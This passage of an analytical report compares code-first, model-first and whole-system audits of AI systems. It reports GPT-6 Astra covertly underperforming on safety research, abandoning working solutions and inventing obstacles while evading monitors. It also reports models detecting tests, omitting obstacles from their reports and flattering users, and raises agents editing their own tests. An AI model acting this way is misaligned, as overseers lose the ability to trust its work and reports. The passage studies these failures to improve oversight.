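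Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is elementary. It assumes that rewriting a harness can put new solutions within reach of an unchanged model, and that each model has a final limit that no harness can raise. If both assumptions hold, progress without changing the model will eventually level off, but it won't necessarily be steady until then.

They propose an experiment to test the first assumption but have not run it. It would give one model four harnesses:

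1. No tools.
2. The agent can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can also write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

The researchers would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks solved in at least one of many attempts. If this share were the same with all four harnesses, the hypothesis would be wrong, and reviewing only the model would miss nothing on these harnesses.

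The available data can't settle the question. Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 in the first round of revision to 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also declined from one commit to the next. Human programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the decline may just be typical of editing, with or without AI.

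ARC-AGI-3 offers some indirect support. A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points with no change to the model. However, people wrote that harness, and the scores don't show whether the model could have solved the games it missed in the standard harness if it had been given more attempts there. In a third setup, Astra could run its own code. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols as it met them. This setup is close to the fourth harness in the proposed experiment, but ARC Prize does not report how much these tools raised the score.

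A company could deal with most of this problem by repeating its tests whenever the harness changes significantly, without auditing the code. It would still need to decide which changes are significant, and it can't rely on release dates if agents write new tools during a task. An agent that can rewrite its own tests might also learn to pass them without doing better work, so someone should at least check whether it has changed them.

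### Code is easier to read, but there is a lot of it

Anyone who can program can see what the 0 in line C does and replace it within a minute, but nobody can find the number in a trained model that makes it flatter people. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI could change the system prompt the same night. Going back to the previous model took about a day, and was possible only because OpenAI still had that model.

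Reviewers have good reason to start with the code because it is easy to read, but it isn't necessarily the most likely source of harm. A company can move a preference out of readable code and leave the model to learn it, as X showed when its boost for paying accounts disappeared from the program. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that publishing code or a model's features is not enough to make a complex system transparent.

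The amount of code is also a problem. Barbaste and colleagues' eleven harnesses total about four million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 5,500 hours, or almost three working years, to read the 1.1 million lines of Codex, and most of what they had read would be out of date by the time they finished.

AI also writes a growing share of the code. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. An auditor who asks why a threshold is 0.70 may find that no person chose it. That makes the reasons for a setting harder to recover, but it strengthens the case for giving each setting a human owner.

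Auditors can avoid reading all the code by listing the settings automatically, replaying past cases to see which settings change outcomes for people, and reading only the code around those. AI can help with the reading, but 30 agents from one model family tended to fail on the same tasks, and a model may similarly overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The company could use a model from another developer and plant known errors in a copy of the code to measure how many the model finds.

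### Values inside the model

Some harmful behavior leaves no trace in orchestration code. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described how GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. When OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap.

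An auditor could have read the entire harness and found the same tools, limits and retry rules in both conditions. The difference was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during training, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behavior. OpenAI added that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right, so the main problem was that the model hid what it was doing.

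This case is a strong objection to reviewing only code. It also shows how a reviewer can find such a problem by giving the model the same job under two descriptions, without understanding the model's inner workings.

Code can sometimes limit a known fault in a model. In two of OpenAI's tests, the newer GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Customers who run the same models in another harness don't get those instructions unless they add them, so a safety result from Codex may not apply to their setup.

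### Testing the whole system instead

A scam does the same harm to its victim whichever line of code let it through, so one could argue that reviewers should test the complete system, fix whatever fails and leave the code to its programmers. HarnessAudit and HarnessSafe show what such tests can find.

Tests can miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs has an 81% chance of never appearing in 210 runs. Many defaults matter only during an outage, which an ordinary test won't include. Someone who reads the code can see what the program will do in an outage without waiting for one.

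Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion in 17–21% of simulated safety tests. When researchers asked models to compare records of tests with records of real use, the models judged the tests less realistic 95% of the time.

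Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by putting the tested model in a real harness, with the system prompt and tools it would have in use. In programming scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the test more realistic than real use 21% of the time, up from 9%. A model that couldn't tell them apart would do so about 50% of the time. The rate for the four other models stayed at or below 3%.

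They also had the model under test suggest how to make each step more realistic. This changed the kind of misbehavior they found. Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. So an unrealistic test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

A threshold of 0.70 works the same way in a test as in real use. Programmers can write code that detects a test, as Volkswagen did for the emissions tests of its diesel cars, but a reviewer with access to the code can look for that. Better tests of the model can't easily replace this advantage of reading the code.

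### Audit-washing

An audit can also do harm by making a bad system look approved. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for cases where a company gets credit for an audit too weak to show whether its practices are acceptable.

For example, the US Federal Trade Commission requires companies to submit privacy assessments after some settlements, but these measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had violated wiretapping laws.

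A code audit could fail in the same way. If the screening company's goal were "hold messages that score 0.70 or above", an auditor could confirm that the program does so and sign the report without anyone asking whether 0.70 was acceptable to the people who receive scams.

Even a critical audit may change little. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and in 2020 the auditors reported that some of the company's decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook did not commit to following all their recommendations. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, said the recommendations were only as good as the action Facebook took on them.

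Model evaluations are open to the same abuse, so the risk of abuse is not a reason to prefer them. Code audits have one advantage, because their findings can be specific enough to check later. A recommendation such as "Facebook should take civil rights more seriously" leaves room for argument about whether the company has complied. But if an auditor reports that an unreadable score counts as 0, anyone with access to the code can check a month later whether it still does. The company may still refuse to change it, unless a regulator or a contract requires a response.

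### Decisions that people make

The technology journalist Casey Newton had a different objection to Facebook's audit. He wrote that even if the company adopted every proposal, nearly every dilemma would "still come down to the decision of one person", meaning its chief executive. An audit of the ranking code would not have changed that. The same objection applies to the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI's software flagged the account but people decided not to call the police.

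Code still influences such decisions, because it selects what people see and often suggests an answer. At SF Express, auditors see the program's recommendation, sometimes a default approval, before they decide. A reviewer therefore has to examine the program together with the instructions given to staff, and check how often people overrule the recommendation.

### Three positions

These arguments lead to three possible positions. In a code-first review, reviewers read the orchestration code and its configuration, and rely on others to evaluate the model. In a model-first review, they evaluate the model and treat the code as ordinary software. In a whole-system review, they test the model, the code and the people who act on the results as one system, and read the code closely wherever a setting affects people.

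The table applies all three to failures from earlier sections and to GPT-6 Astra's safety research.

| Failure | Code first | Model first | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening service counts an unreadable score as 0 | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| SF Express program never calls its AI model | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Uber's car forgets a pedestrian's path, then delays braking | Finds both rules, but not how often labels change | Finds the unstable labels, but not their effect | Finds it if a test includes someone crossing mid-road |
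| Voting agents fail on the same tasks | Finds the voting rule, but not the shared errors | Misses it if each agent has a separate test | Finds it by counting shared errors |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Misses it | Finds it if a test covers flattery | The same, and also examines the rule for releasing updates |
| GPT-6 Astra does worse work on safety research | Misses it | Finds it with matched tasks | Finds it with matched tasks |
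| OpenAI staff don't report the Tumbler Ridge account | Misses it | Misses it | Finds the criterion they used, but can't settle whether it was right |

The whole-system column looks best partly because of hindsight. We now know which tests would have exposed these failures, but a reviewer at the time would have had to think of them. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but released the GPT-4o update without a test for it.

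A whole-system review can also overlook a setting because nobody realizes that it affects people. For example, the screening service's 30-second timeout is harmless until the judges slow down, when it becomes a value judgment. A code-first reviewer who lists every setting would at least have recorded it. The whole-system reviewer can use that list to replay past cases with each setting changed before deciding which code to read.

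A broader review also makes audit-washing easier, because a company can interview a few managers, run some tests and call it a review of the whole system. With a code audit, anyone can check whether all 13 settings were covered. To prevent audit-washing in a broader review, the reviewer should name in advance the people whose decisions it covers, the settings it will test and the harms it will look for.

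Model-first review has an economic advantage that the table leaves out. If 1,000 companies build on the same model, one good evaluation of that model helps all of them, while auditing their code would take 1,000 separate reviews. The model's developer usually can't see its customers' thresholds or defaults, but it can test the model in its own harness and a few common ones, and publish the settings it used. A company that uses the model to screen messages or approve loans knows much more about the people affected and, unlike the developer, can change line C.
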